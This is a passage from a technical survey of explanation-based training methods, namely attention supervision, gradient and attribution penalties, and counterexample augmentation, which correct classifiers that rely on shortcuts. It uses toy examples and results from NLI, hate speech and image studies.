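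To turn this explanation into a target, a program marks every word of the pair that also appears in the explanation, except for very common words such as "a". It marks "swims", "sleeping" and both occurrences of "dog", and gives each of the four a target of 0.25. The program scales the highlights in the same way and averages the two targets. When people highlighted words only in the second sentence, the program uses the written explanation alone, so that some attention is directed to the first sentence too. On development data, accuracy rose by 0.52 points with highlights alone, 0.46 with written explanations alone, and 0.57 with both.

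Stacey and colleagues supervised the summary token's attention in the last layer. Heads in one layer can serve different functions, so training all 12 to attend to the same words might damage some of them. The researchers trained each head separately, ranked the heads by the resulting accuracy, and then supervised the best 1, 3, 6, 9 or 12 together. Supervising the best three worked best. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 25 training runs.

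| Test set | Plain BERT | Supervised attention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test (in-domain) | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 |
| MNLI matched | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 |
| MNLI mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 | +0.84 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 |

SNLI-hard contains the test pairs that a model got wrong when it saw only the second sentence. The other four sets are out-of-domain. MNLI has two test sets of sentence pairs from other sources, HANS contains pairs on which simple rules about sentence structure fail, and people wrote the ANLI pairs to be difficult for models. The in-domain gain was four more correct answers per thousand, and the gains on MNLI were about twice as large. The gain on HANS was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing seven sets, and accuracy on ANLI did not improve.

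A control experiment suggests that the content of the explanations mattered. Shuffling the target weights within each sentence kept the attention loss but removed the information about which words were important. Accuracy fell below plain BERT's, to 89.50% on the SNLI test set and between 71% and 72% on both MNLI sets.

The changes in attention may also explain why the model improved more on SNLI-hard than on the ordinary test set. In SNLI, a model can often guess the label from the second sentence alone. The first sentence and the separator after it received only 23% of the summary token's attention in plain BERT's last layer, but 51% when all 12 heads were supervised.

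Attention supervision may help stronger models less and be more useful when training sets are small. It raised the SNLI test accuracy of DeBERTa, a more accurate relative of BERT, only from 92.59% to 92.69%. Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, found it especially effective with little training data. Their method averages attention across all heads and trains the model to reduce the divergence between that average and the human highlights. When Stacey and colleagues adapted this method to e-SNLI, it matched the gain from their own method on MNLI but improved SNLI accuracy by only 0.22 points.

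### Hate speech

HateXplain made hate speech detection the main task for testing attention supervision. For this dataset, crowd workers labeled 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab as hateful, offensive or normal. They also highlighted the words that justified each hateful or offensive label, about 5.5 per post. For normal posts, which have no highlights, Mathew and colleagues set a target that spread attention evenly over all words.

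Researchers usually measure how well a model's attention matches human highlights with two scores from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019). Token F1 measures how well the words the model selects predict the words people marked. Overlap F1 first divides the number of words in both selections by the number in either, then counts a match only if the result exceeds one half. If people mark "made it moving" and the model selects "it moving", the overlap is ⅔, which is a match. If the model selects "Spielberg" and "moving", the overlap is ¼, which is not. Because of this threshold, a moderate shift in attention can greatly change overlap F1.

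Mathew and colleagues' supervision made BERT a slightly better classifier, but BERT's attention matched the highlights less well than before. An older type of network, which reads the text word by word and has a single attention layer on top, matched the highlights better than BERT did but classified posts less accurately.

Eilertsen and colleagues obtained a much closer match with Supervised Rational Attention. They supervise a single head in the ninth of BERT's 12 layers and apply the attention loss only to hateful and offensive posts with highlights. The table also includes masked rationale prediction, a 2022 method by Kim, Lee and Sohn. It hides some of the highlight marks, trains the network to restore them, and then trains it on the labels. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three classes.

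| Model | Macro F1 | Overlap F1 | Token F1 | Subgroup fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 0.674 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.762 |
| BERT, HateXplain supervision | 0.687 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.807 |
| Older network, HateXplain supervision | 0.629 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.691 |
| Masked rationale prediction | 0.699 | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.815 |
| Supervised Rational Attention | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.714 |
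| Same method with $\lambda = 0$ | 0.671 | 0.019 | 0.122 | 0.717 |

Overlap F1 reached 0.539, compared with 0.222 for the best earlier model. Macro F1 was between that of plain BERT and that of masked rationale prediction. People had marked 94% of the words that the supervised head selected, but the head missed about 42% of the words they had marked.

The fairness score covers posts that mention a particular group, such as women or refugees. It measures how reliably the classifier rates harmful posts as more toxic than normal ones, and random guessing would score 0.5. Supervised Rational Attention scored 0.714, below plain BERT's 0.762. But the BERT figure comes from Mathew and colleagues' experiments. When Eilertsen and colleagues trained their own model without attention supervision, it scored 0.717, so the supervision probably did not cause the drop.

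Eilertsen and colleagues report that their method misses fewer harmful posts about particular groups, scoring 0.835 against 0.763 for BERT with HateXplain supervision. But their own model without attention supervision already scored 0.817, so supervision added only 0.018. In Portuguese, stronger supervision may have lowered the subgroup score, which fell from 0.920 at a weight of 0.05 to 0.869 at a weight of 20.

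The choice of head hardly mattered. Eilertsen and colleagues tried every head in the ninth layer, and averaged the heads within each of the last six layers. Overlap F1 stayed between 0.52 and 0.55. The network can apparently learn to reproduce the highlights almost anywhere in its upper half, with little effect on the labels it predicts.

Scores also depend on how researchers combine annotators' highlights. When Muscato and colleagues trained the same method on every word that any annotator had marked, overlap F1 fell from 0.539 to 0.484. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) also keeps every marked word and reports an overlap of 0.38 and a token F1 of 0.60 for attention on HateXplain. These figures are therefore not directly comparable with those of Eilertsen and colleagues.

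### Moral reasons as targets

Insults differ between languages and cultures, so attention trained on insulting words may not transfer well. Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* that the moral concerns behind hate speech are more stable. They had experts annotate 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments using Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The experts highlighted the words that justified each category, and the model's attention was trained to match these highlights.

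With BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, accuracy at detecting hate speech rose from 90.3% to 91.1%, or six more correct answers on a test set of about 700 comments. Overlap F1 rose from 0.761 to 0.836. In the harder task of naming the moral concerns, BERTimbau's macro F1 rose from 0.757 to 0.772 and its token F1 from 0.725 to 0.966, but multilingual BERT's macro F1 fell from 0.197 to 0.170. Vargas and colleagues tested only Portuguese comments, so they have not yet shown that moral highlights transfer better between languages.

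The results also show that a model can score well on overlap by selecting the right words, yet classify little better than chance. Without any supervision, multilingual BERT detected hate speech with an accuracy of only 53% on a collection where half the comments are offensive, but its overlap F1 was 0.819, higher than unsupervised BERTimbau's 0.761.

*Less Is Moral* (2026) presents a system that uses highlights when it produces its output. One part of the network learns to predict which words people would mark, and another mixes this prediction with the ordinary attention in learned proportions. In an equal mixture, the running example's weights of 0.70 for "Spielberg" and 0.20 for "moving" would become 0.35 and 0.60. The system needs no human marks at prediction time, but its attention depends on how accurately it predicts them.

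### Better explanations, by which measure?

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) asked people to compare explanations from two networks trained on the 1,800 film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated. Both networks process each sentence separately and then combine the sentences using learned weights. One network learned its weights from the highlights, while the other learned them from the labels alone. Crowd workers saw 166 test reviews that both networks had classified correctly, with each network's three highest-weighted sentences marked, and chose the selection that better supported the label.

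The workers preferred the supervised network's sentences for 72 reviews and the unsupervised network's for 34, and judged the two equal for 60. The unsupervised network often selected descriptions of the plot, while the supervised one selected more of the reviewer's opinions. The workers saw only the review, the label and the marked sentences, so they could judge whether those sentences were plausible reasons for the label but could not tell which ones had influenced the prediction.

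The design of these networks makes their weights more informative than BERT's. Each sentence stays separate until the final mixture, so a sentence with a weight near zero can barely affect the output. In BERT, earlier layers mix information between words, so by the ninth layer the representation of "moving" may contain information about "Spielberg". The other 143 heads can also still use the name directly. DeYoung and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers easily trained attention weights to be misleading.

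A high overlap score after supervision shows that training on the highlights worked. To find out whether anything else changed, researchers can use an attribution method that was not used in training. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) calls the method used in training the "guided" one.

Mathew and colleagues also explained their models with LIME, which allows such a check. In the older network, supervision raised the attention's token F1 from 0.369 to 0.506 but LIME's from 0.386 to 0.407, so by LIME's measure the network relied only slightly more on the marked words. In BERT, LIME's token F1 fell from 0.468 to 0.452 with supervision.

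Another check is to delete the words with the highest attention weights, which should sharply reduce the model's confidence if it relies on them. In the experiment by Vargas and colleagues, supervised attention matched people's highlights better, but deleting the selected words reduced BERTimbau's confidence in its hate speech predictions by 0.153, compared with 0.173 before supervision. Keeping only the selected words preserved slightly more of the confidence than before, so the two tests give opposite results on whether supervision made attention a better guide to the words the model relies on.

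An explanation that supports the predicted label well can also make an error harder to notice. Strout and colleagues found that, on the few reviews both networks misclassified, the supervised network tended to select sentences supporting the wrong label, while the unsupervised network selected more sentences supporting the correct one. Someone checking for errors would therefore have had more reason to doubt the unsupervised network's predictions, though there were too few reviews for a firm conclusion.

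## How are gradients and other importance scores corrected?

A network trained to attend to "moving" can still use "Spielberg", because later layers may not use what the attention selected. An input gradient reflects every layer between a word and the output, so correcting the gradient acts on the whole network. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) compared gradients with attention in *Taking a HINT*, using a model that answers questions about images. They masked each image region in turn and recorded how much the score of the model's answer changed. Gradients matched these changes better than attention did, though far from perfectly. The ranking of regions by change in score had a correlation of 0.48 with the gradients and 0.10 with the attention weights.

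### Training on a gradient

In the toy classifier, where each input is 1 if the review contains a given word and 0 if it does not, the input gradient for "Spielberg" is the word's weight, 2.0. To shrink this gradient, the training program differentiates the output with respect to the input, then differentiates the result with respect to each of the model's parameters. Here the squared gradient is $w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of "Spielberg". Its derivative is $2w$, or 4.0, so a training step that reduces the squared gradient lowers the weight. In a neural network the input gradient depends on many parameters, but standard software can still differentiate it if every part of the network can be differentiated twice.

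Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992 that shrinking all of a network's input gradients can improve its results on new data. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez shrank only the gradients of inputs that a person had marked as irrelevant. They chose gradients partly for speed, since training needs fresh explanations on every pass through the data. On a laptop, LIME took 2.59 seconds to explain one newsgroup post, while computing a gradient took about half a millisecond.

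### The "right for the right reasons" loss

The full training objective has three terms:

$$L = \sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 +\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the ordinary label loss, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k is the correct class for example $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the model's probability for that class. The second is the explanation loss. Its mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person marked input $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, the reverse of a rationale. The third keeps all the parameters $\theta_i$ small, as is common in training. The settings $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the last two terms. An example without annotations has a mask of zeros, so it adds nothing to the explanation loss.

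Suppose a person crosses out "Spielberg" in "Spielberg made it moving". The toy classifier's probability for the positive class is $p = 0.924$, so the sum over the two classes is $\ln p + \ln(1-p)$. Its gradient with respect to the input for "Spielberg" is

$$(1-2p)\,w = (1 - 1.848) \times 2.0 \approx -1.70$$

The penalty is the square, about 2.88. The gradient is negative because more "Spielberg" would make the negative class even less probable, which lowers the sum.

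With $\lambda_1 = 0.03$, the penalty adds 0.086 to the total loss, about as much as the label loss of 0.079. In a training step of size 1, with $\lambda_2$ set to zero, the label loss raises the weight of "Spielberg" by 0.076 and the penalty lowers it by 0.115, so the weight falls from 2.00 to 1.96. The weight of "moving" rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and those of "made" and "it" rise from 0 to 0.05. Repeating the step drives the weight of "Spielberg" towards zero, and the prediction comes to depend on the other words.

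The sum over classes matters in this example because the alternatives would barely penalise the classifier for relying on a shortcut when its prediction is confident. The gradient of the predicted class's probability is only 0.14, and the gradient of its logarithm is 0.15, because a confident prediction hardly changes when one input changes slightly. Ross and colleagues found that log-probabilities worked best in practice, and that summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone.

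However, the summed gradient is zero whenever the probability is 0.5, whatever the weight, because it contains the factor $1-2p$. For "Spielberg made it dull", with a probability of 0.62, the penalty is only 0.24. If "dull" had a weight of −2.0 instead of −1.5, the total and the penalty would both be zero, although "Spielberg" would still have a weight of 2.0. A model can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming less certain. With $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, the same training step lowers the weight of "Spielberg" to 1.69, but it also lowers the weight of "moving" to 0.48.

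Developers usually choose settings like the penalty weight $\lambda_1$ by measuring accuracy on held-out data, but if that data contains the same shortcut, this method would favour a weak penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the label loss and the explanation loss are about equal. In their tests, a value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but with a much larger value the network did no better than random guessing.

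The loss can also help when nobody knows which inputs are irrelevant. Ross and colleagues trained a network, masked the inputs with the largest gradients, and trained a second network that had to find other evidence. They tried this on small artificial images that either of two rules could classify, one based on the corners and the other on the top row. The first network used the corners and the second used the top row. A third network, trained with both masked, could only guess. An expert could then choose between the first two networks.

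### Other scores to penalise

The gradient for a single pixel gives little information about the object in an image. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) keeps the loss but replaces the input $x$ with $h$, the output of the network's last convolutional layer. That layer responds to larger visual patterns and still preserves their locations.

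The change corresponds to an explanation method called Grad-CAM, which computes the gradient of a class's score with respect to each of the layer's feature maps, which are grids showing where a pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. Schramowski and colleagues used the new loss on a network that recognised diseased sugar-beet leaves mainly from the nutrient gel beneath them. After a biologist masked the background, the network relied on the leaf.

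Training still needs second derivatives, but the first derivative passes only through the layers above $h$. The resulting map is coarse, however, and must be stretched to the size of the image. The method also requires a convolutional network, so it does not apply to BERT.

Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, in *Right for Better Reasons*, object that input gradients only approximate the boundary between a model's classes. They instead constrain influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if it were retrained with a training example slightly altered. This accounts for the effect of training but takes a lot of computation, because the explanation contains second derivatives and an exact training step would need third derivatives. When Friedrich and colleagues tested the method, it was slow and hard to tune, and they had to cap the loss to stop the gradients from growing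 out of control.

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) introduced contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), which avoids second derivatives. As the network processes an input, CDEP splits each layer's result into $\beta$, the part that comes from chosen words or pixels, and $\gamma$, the remainder. In the toy classifier, the total of 2.5 splits into $\beta = 2.0$ for "Spielberg" and $\gamma = 0.5$. The explanation loss is the absolute difference between $\beta$, after conversion to probabilities, and the value the person wants.

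CDEP can also score groups of inputs, such as the phrase "hardly moving". In one experiment with coloured digits, Rieger and colleagues penalised single pixels, which carry only colour, but not groups of pixels, which can form shapes. CDEP computes its scores while moving from input to output, so training needs only one ordinary forward and backward pass. Gradient penalties more than double the memory needed, while CDEP adds a small constant amount. The savings are largest when developers retrain only the last layers of a network. In a test on small digit images, though, CDEP used about as much time and memory as the gradient methods.

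### Gradients for words

Gradients are harder to interpret for words, because a word like "Spielberg" can't be changed by a small amount. The toy classifier's gradient describes a review that contains the name, say, 1.01 times. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and a small change to one of those numbers usually produces a list that matches no word. The gradient then describes how the network treats inputs that no text can produce. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that people would find it hard to interpret or mask the numbers in an embedding. Their own newsgroup classifier avoided the problem by using a list of 5,000 scores, one per word.

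The usual solution is to combine the numbers into one score per word. Input times gradient multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the products, which takes about as much computation as the gradient alone. The score estimates the effect of shrinking the whole embedding to zero. Suppose the embedding is (1, 2) and the gradients are 0.5 and −0.2. The products are 0.5 and −0.4, so the score is only 0.1. Because positive and negative products can cancel, a penalty on the score could miss a word that the network uses heavily.

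Integrated gradients extend this idea by averaging the gradient over many points between an uninformative baseline and the actual input, then multiplying the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. For the toy classifier, the baseline could be an empty review, with a probability of 0.5. "Spielberg" then scores 0.34 and "moving" 0.08, which add up to the rise from 0.5 to 0.92. Input times gradient, computed on the probability, would give them 0.14 and 0.04, because it uses only the gradient at the actual input, where the probability has almost stopped rising.

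Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a convolutional network on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, of which 9.7% were toxic. The ordinary network gave the sentence "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915. To correct this, they added a penalty based on integrated gradients:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2$$

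Here $a_i$ is the attribution of word $i$ and $t_i$ is its target. The target was 0 for a list of words that name groups of people, and all other words had no target. After training, the probability was 0.141 for "I am gay" and 0.144 for "I am straight".

The table compares the penalty with other remedies. F1 comes from real comments, and the other scores come from artificial sentences made by putting each group's name into the same templates. AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a random toxic sentence as more toxic than a random harmless one. The two gaps measure bias as they do in the FIND experiments.

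| Training method | F1, real comments | AUC, templates | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| More weight on comments with group names | 0.739 | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| All group names replaced by one symbol | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Penalty added after ordinary training | 0.720 | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

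Replacing the names removed the gaps completely but lowered F1 by 12 points, while the penalty nearly removed the gaps and slightly improved F1. The last row shows that developers can repair an existing network with two more passes through the data. Liu and Avci point out that their method also makes the network rely less on a group's name when someone uses it as an insult. The templates contain few such cases, so they may not reveal this fault.

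Computing gradients at 50 points increased training time from one minute to 30, while using 10 points kept it to six. To avoid more computation, Liu and Avci treated the embeddings as constants when they differentiated the penalty, so the penalty changed the embeddings only indirectly, through the rest of the network. Still, the embedding of "gay", which had been closest to those of insults, moved closer to mostly neutral words.

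### Masking identity words

A score based on masking whole words avoids the problem of small steps between embeddings. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, applied one to BERT, which had classified a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa as hate speech. They listed 25 words, such as "muslim" and "gay", that had large weights in a simple hate speech classifier, and penalised BERT for relying on them:

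$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{w} \phi(w)^2, \qquad \phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\,]$$

The sum covers the listed words in a post. The score $s(x)$ is the model's output for "hate" minus its output for "not hate", and $x \setminus w$ is the post with word $w$ masked. In the simpler version, $\phi$ is the change in this score when $w$ is masked in the original post. The fuller version also replaces the neighbouring words with several samples from a language model and averages the change over them, which is the expectation $\mathbb{E}$. This separates the effect of the word itself from the effect of combining it with its neighbours. The penalty can then discourage BERT from treating "muslim" as hateful in itself without preventing it from recognising hateful phrases that contain the word.

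Kennedy and colleagues trained the models on 24,353 posts from Gab and tested them on other Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles containing the listed words. They assumed that these articles contained no hate speech outside quotations, so every article a model flagged counted as a false alarm. In *Reproducibility Report*, Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated most of the experiments with the original code. The table gives F1 on Gab and accuracy on the articles, both in percent.

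| Training method | F1, original | Articles, original | F1, repeat | Articles, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Listed words removed from all texts | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Simple masking, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| Masking with new neighbours, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| Masking with new neighbours, $\alpha = 1$ | 66.7 | 90.1 | not tested | not tested |

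Removing the words reduced false alarms but made BERT miss more hate speech. The fuller penalty with $\alpha = 1$ reduced false alarms just as much and lowered F1 by only about one point. With $\alpha = 0.1$, both scores rose in both studies, but accuracy on the articles had a standard deviation of about 5 points across runs, roughly the size of the gain.

Results on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, were less consistent. With $\alpha = 1$, Kennedy and colleagues found that accuracy on the articles rose from 92.3% to 95.4%, but Purohit and colleagues found that it fell from 91.9% to 90.9%. On a new set of Twitter posts, Purohit and colleagues found that the fuller penalty raised F1 from 51.6 to 66.4 and the simpler one to 69.1.

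Both versions need much less computation than integrated gradients. One pass through the Gab posts took five minutes with plain BERT, nearly 13 with simple masking and nearly 20 with new neighbours. Both versions used less than 10% more memory than plain BERT.

### Penalising wrong evidence or rewarding right evidence

People can name wrong evidence more easily than right evidence, partly because, according to Friedrich and colleagues, the irrelevant area of an image is usually much larger than the relevant one. Ross and colleagues preferred penalties because the right gradient for an irrelevant input is zero, but nobody knows in advance how large the gradient of a relevant input should be. In many models, even a relevant input should have a small gradient when the prediction is far from the boundary between classes.

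If the attributions are faithful, a penalty makes a model rely less on the evidence that people marked, but it does not ensure that the model relies on good evidence instead. Friedrich and colleagues penalised a skin lesion classifier for relying on coloured patches, which appear only beside harmless lesions. The corrected model's explanations then highlighted the dark corners of some images, another shortcut that the researchers had not known about. Similarly, if a person crosses out "Spielberg", the model may rely on the name of his usual composer instead.

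HINT, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, rewards the right evidence. They used records of which parts of a blurred image people had sharpened in order to answer a question, which covered about 6% of the questions in their dataset. Human scores and gradients have different scales, so HINT compares only their rankings. For every pair of regions that the gradients rank in the opposite order from people, it adds the difference between the two gradients to the loss:

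$$L = \sum_{(r',\,r)\, \in\, S} \left|\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_{r}\right| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

$S$ is the set of pairs in the wrong order, $r$ is the region in each pair that people ranked higher, and $\alpha$ is the gradient of the correct answer's score, summed over the numbers that represent a region. Because $\alpha$ is a gradient, training with HINT also requires second derivatives.

In the toy classifier, "Spielberg" has a gradient of 2.0 and "moving" has 0.5. If a person ranks "moving" first, the ranking loss is 1.5. The loss falls to zero once "moving" has the larger gradient, for example 1.3 against 1.2, even though the classifier still relies heavily on "Spielberg". When Friedrich and colleagues compared HINT with other methods, they replaced the ranking with a squared distance from the human marks, which sets a specific target for each region.

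HINT raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7% on questions whose usual answers differ between training and testing. Applying the same ranking loss to attention instead gave an accuracy of 39.4%. This suggests that correcting gradients changes a model's answers more than correcting attention does, though later controls with random highlights cast doubt on whether the human highlights caused the gain.

Sometimes a model needs information that people would want it to ignore. Rieger and colleagues trained networks to predict which defendants would commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the ordinary network wrongly classified 47% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants as high-risk. Hiding each defendant's race hardly changed these rates, partly because other recorded facts, such as age, differ between the groups. Rieger and colleagues then used CDEP to increase the importance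 of race and its interactions with other facts. The error rates fell to 39% and 20%, and overall accuracy did not drop.

Rewards can also replace some training data. Liu and Avci set a target attribution of 1 for words on a list of insults, and trained their network on small samples of the Wikipedia comments. With 5% of the data, the average attribution of "moron" rose from 0.002 to 0.462. The network was much more accurate than an ordinary one when trained on 1% or 5% of the comments, but the advantage shrank as the ordinary network learned the insults from more data. With the smallest samples, a rule that flagged every comment containing a listed word outperformed both networks.

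## How do counterexamples and edited texts teach the same lesson?

A gradient penalty works only if software can differentiate the model twice, which rules out decision trees and any model that developers can query but whose internals they can't access. Correcting a model with new training examples avoids this requirement, because every model learns from examples. A new example can change the evidence the model wrongly relied on while keeping the label, or it can keep that evidence and flip the label.

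### CAIPI, line by line

CAIPI, the method of Teso and Kersting, starts with a few labelled texts, a larger pool of unlabelled ones and a fixed number of rounds. The program fits a model $f$ to the labelled texts and then repeats these steps:

1. Query: the program picks a text $x$ from the pool.
2. Predict: the model assigns a label to $x$.
3. Explain: LIME lists the words that most influenced the prediction.
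4. Correct: the person confirms or corrects the label, and lists the words that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant. Call this set $C$.
5. Convert: for each word in $C$, the program makes $c$ copies of $x$ with that word changed and gives each copy the same label as $x$.
6. Refit: the program adds $x$ and its copies to the labelled texts and fits the model again.

In the third step, LIME fits its linear model $g$ by minimising

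$$\sum_{x'} s(x,x')\,\big(f(x')-g(x')\big)^2$$

where $x'$ runs over variants of $x$ with some words removed, and $s(x,x')$ gives more weight to variants that resemble $x$. LIME also limits how many words may have a non-zero weight in $g$, so that the person sees a short list. Because it samples the variants at random, it can explain the same prediction differently each time. Teso and Kersting therefore ran it ten times and kept the words it selected most often.

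Suppose the person crosses out "Spielberg" in "Spielberg made it moving" and $c$ is 3, so the program adds three positive copies with other names. If the new names have no weight yet, the toy classifier gives each copy a total of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. The three copies together add 1.42 to the loss, while the original adds only 0.08. A training step of size 1 then raises the weight of "moving" from 0.50 to 1.71, but the weight of "Spielberg" rises only from 2.00 to 2.08. The weights of "made" and "it" also rise from 0 to 1.21, and training on negative reviews that contain those words later lowers them again.

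The copies do not lower the weight of "Spielberg" directly. They make the name unnecessary, and a classifier that has to keep its weights small will then rely on it less. Teso and Kersting explain this with a support vector machine, which in its simplest form must give every positive text a total of at least 1 while keeping the sum of the squared weights as small as possible. Leave out "made" and "it", which occur in reviews of both kinds. With the original review alone, the best solution gives "Spielberg" and "moving" 0.5 each. With $c$ copies, each containing a different new name, it is

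$$w_{\text{moving}} = \frac{c+1}{c+2}, \qquad w_{\text{name}} = \frac{1}{c+2}$$

so the weight of "Spielberg" falls to 0.33 with one copy, 0.20 with three and 0.14 with five. All the names end up with the same weight, which means that swapping one for another no longer changes the total. A single copy that deleted the name would bring its weight to zero in this example, but many models need some value in every position, such as a colour for every pixel.

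### How well the copies work

Teso and Kersting first tested the conversion step on its own, with images of clothing. They put a small grey patch in a corner of each image. The patch's shade depended on the type of clothing in the training images but was random in the test images. A neural network trained without corrections got 48% of the test images right. Adding one copy of each training image with a randomised patch raised this to 82%, and three copies raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. Five copies brought no further gain. Schramowski and colleagues add that accuracy on the training images fell from 97% to between 92% and 93%, as expected if the network relied less on the patch.

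Another experiment used the small coloured images of Ross and colleagues, which either of two rules can classify. A program simulated a person who wanted the model to learn one of the rules. The counterexamples had little effect on a standard support vector machine, which could classify them correctly while still using both rules. They did steer a version that favours few non-zero weights towards the intended rule. So although any model can train on counterexamples, their effect depends on the model.

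For text, Teso and Kersting used the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, with headers and footers removed. They trained a logistic regression model and queried the posts for which its predictions were least certain. To simulate feedback, they used a statistical procedure called feature selection to mark about a fifth of the words as relevant, and a program crossed out any other word that LIME listed. The program adapted the contrast examples of Zaidan and colleagues instead of making $c$ copies. The model's explanations consistently matched the relevant words better than those of a model trained on labels alone.

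This is weaker evidence than the image experiments, because nobody planted a shortcut in the posts and no person judged which words were relevant. Feature selection typically favours words that predict the label. The name of a frequent poster, such as "Keith", predicts it very well, so the procedure could have marked the name as relevant and left the shortcut in place.

Teso and Kersting also tested whether people notice when a model makes predictions for the wrong reasons. They showed 17 students three recorded training sessions on tiny black-and-white images, with identical predictions in each. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the model had learned the correct rule, compared with 65% when the explanations came to highlight the right pixels and 12% when they never did. The students only watched, so the study does not show whether they could have corrected the model.

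### What the copies cannot do

Counterexamples work with any model, but they require more data. If a person crosses out two words in each of 100 reviews and $c$ is 3, the training set grows by 600 texts. Teso and Kersting suggest adding only the copies that would affect the current model, but they did not test this.

The biased examples also stay in the training set, so "Spielberg" still occurs only in positive reviews. CAIPI can take replacement words from other texts with the same label, but other positive reviews may name other admired directors, and those names are shortcuts too.

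Finally, the program keeps the label without checking that it still fits. If someone carelessly crosses out "hardly" in "The ending was hardly moving", a copy could read "The ending was truly moving" and still carry the label "negative". To deal with unreliable corrections, Teso and Kersting give the copies less weight in training.

### Setting an attribution to any value

Crossing out a feature amounts to declaring that it should have no influence whatsoever. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions*, let the expert choose any value. Their simplest version defines the attribution of feature $i$ as

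$$R_i = f(x) - f(x_{i \to b})$$

where $x_{i \to b}$ is the input with feature $i$ replaced by a background value $b$, such as the average. If the correct output for $x$ is $y$ and the expert wants the attribution to be $R_i^*$, then the output for the altered input should be $y - R_i^*$. The program adds the altered input to the training data with that target.

Suppose a house is worth 300,000 dollars and an expert attributes 40,000 of that to its large garden. The program adds the same house with an average garden and a price of 260,000. Under CAIPI, the expert could only leave the garden alone or mark it as irrelevant, and marking it would add the house with an average garden at the full 300,000. When the desired attribution is zero, the two methods produce the same example.

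In a test with a linear model of five features, the new method needed only one fully corrected explanation to recover every weight. CAIPI's error grew, because each correction pushed towards zero a weight that should not have been zero. On Boston house prices, CAIPI did worse than training on the targets alone, while the new method did better.

These comparisons put CAIPI at a disadvantage because the simulated expert treated the least important feature as irrelevant even though it had a real effect, whereas CAIPI was meant for features that should have none. The "correct" attributions also came from a model that already had access to the answers. Michiels and colleagues tried a more realistic source by turning the phrase "women and children first" into attributions for predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic. This beat both CAIPI and training without explanations, but they doubt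 that correcting attributions always takes less time than labelling more examples.

With two classes, labelled 1 and 0, an attribution of 1 means that changing the feature changes the class. If someone gives "moving" an attribution of 1 and the background word is "dull", the program adds "Spielberg made it dull" with the label "negative". The original film collection lacked this review, though Michiels and colleagues tested the method only on numerical data and tables.

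### Editing a text until its label changes

People can write such reviews themselves. A counterfactual edit changes a text just enough to change its correct label and leaves the rest, including any shortcuts, as it was. The toy classifier gets the edit "Spielberg made it dull" wrong, with a loss of 0.97. A training step of size 1 on the original and the edit lowers the weight of "Spielberg" from 2.00 to 1.45. CAIPI's copies raised that weight slightly because none of them paired the name with a negative label.

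In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers edit film reviews and sentence pairs. They told workers to reverse the sentiment of a review, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced adjectives or changed the star rating, and others put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic. In the pilot studies, an edit took about five minutes. The final collection has 2,440 reviews, each with one edited version.

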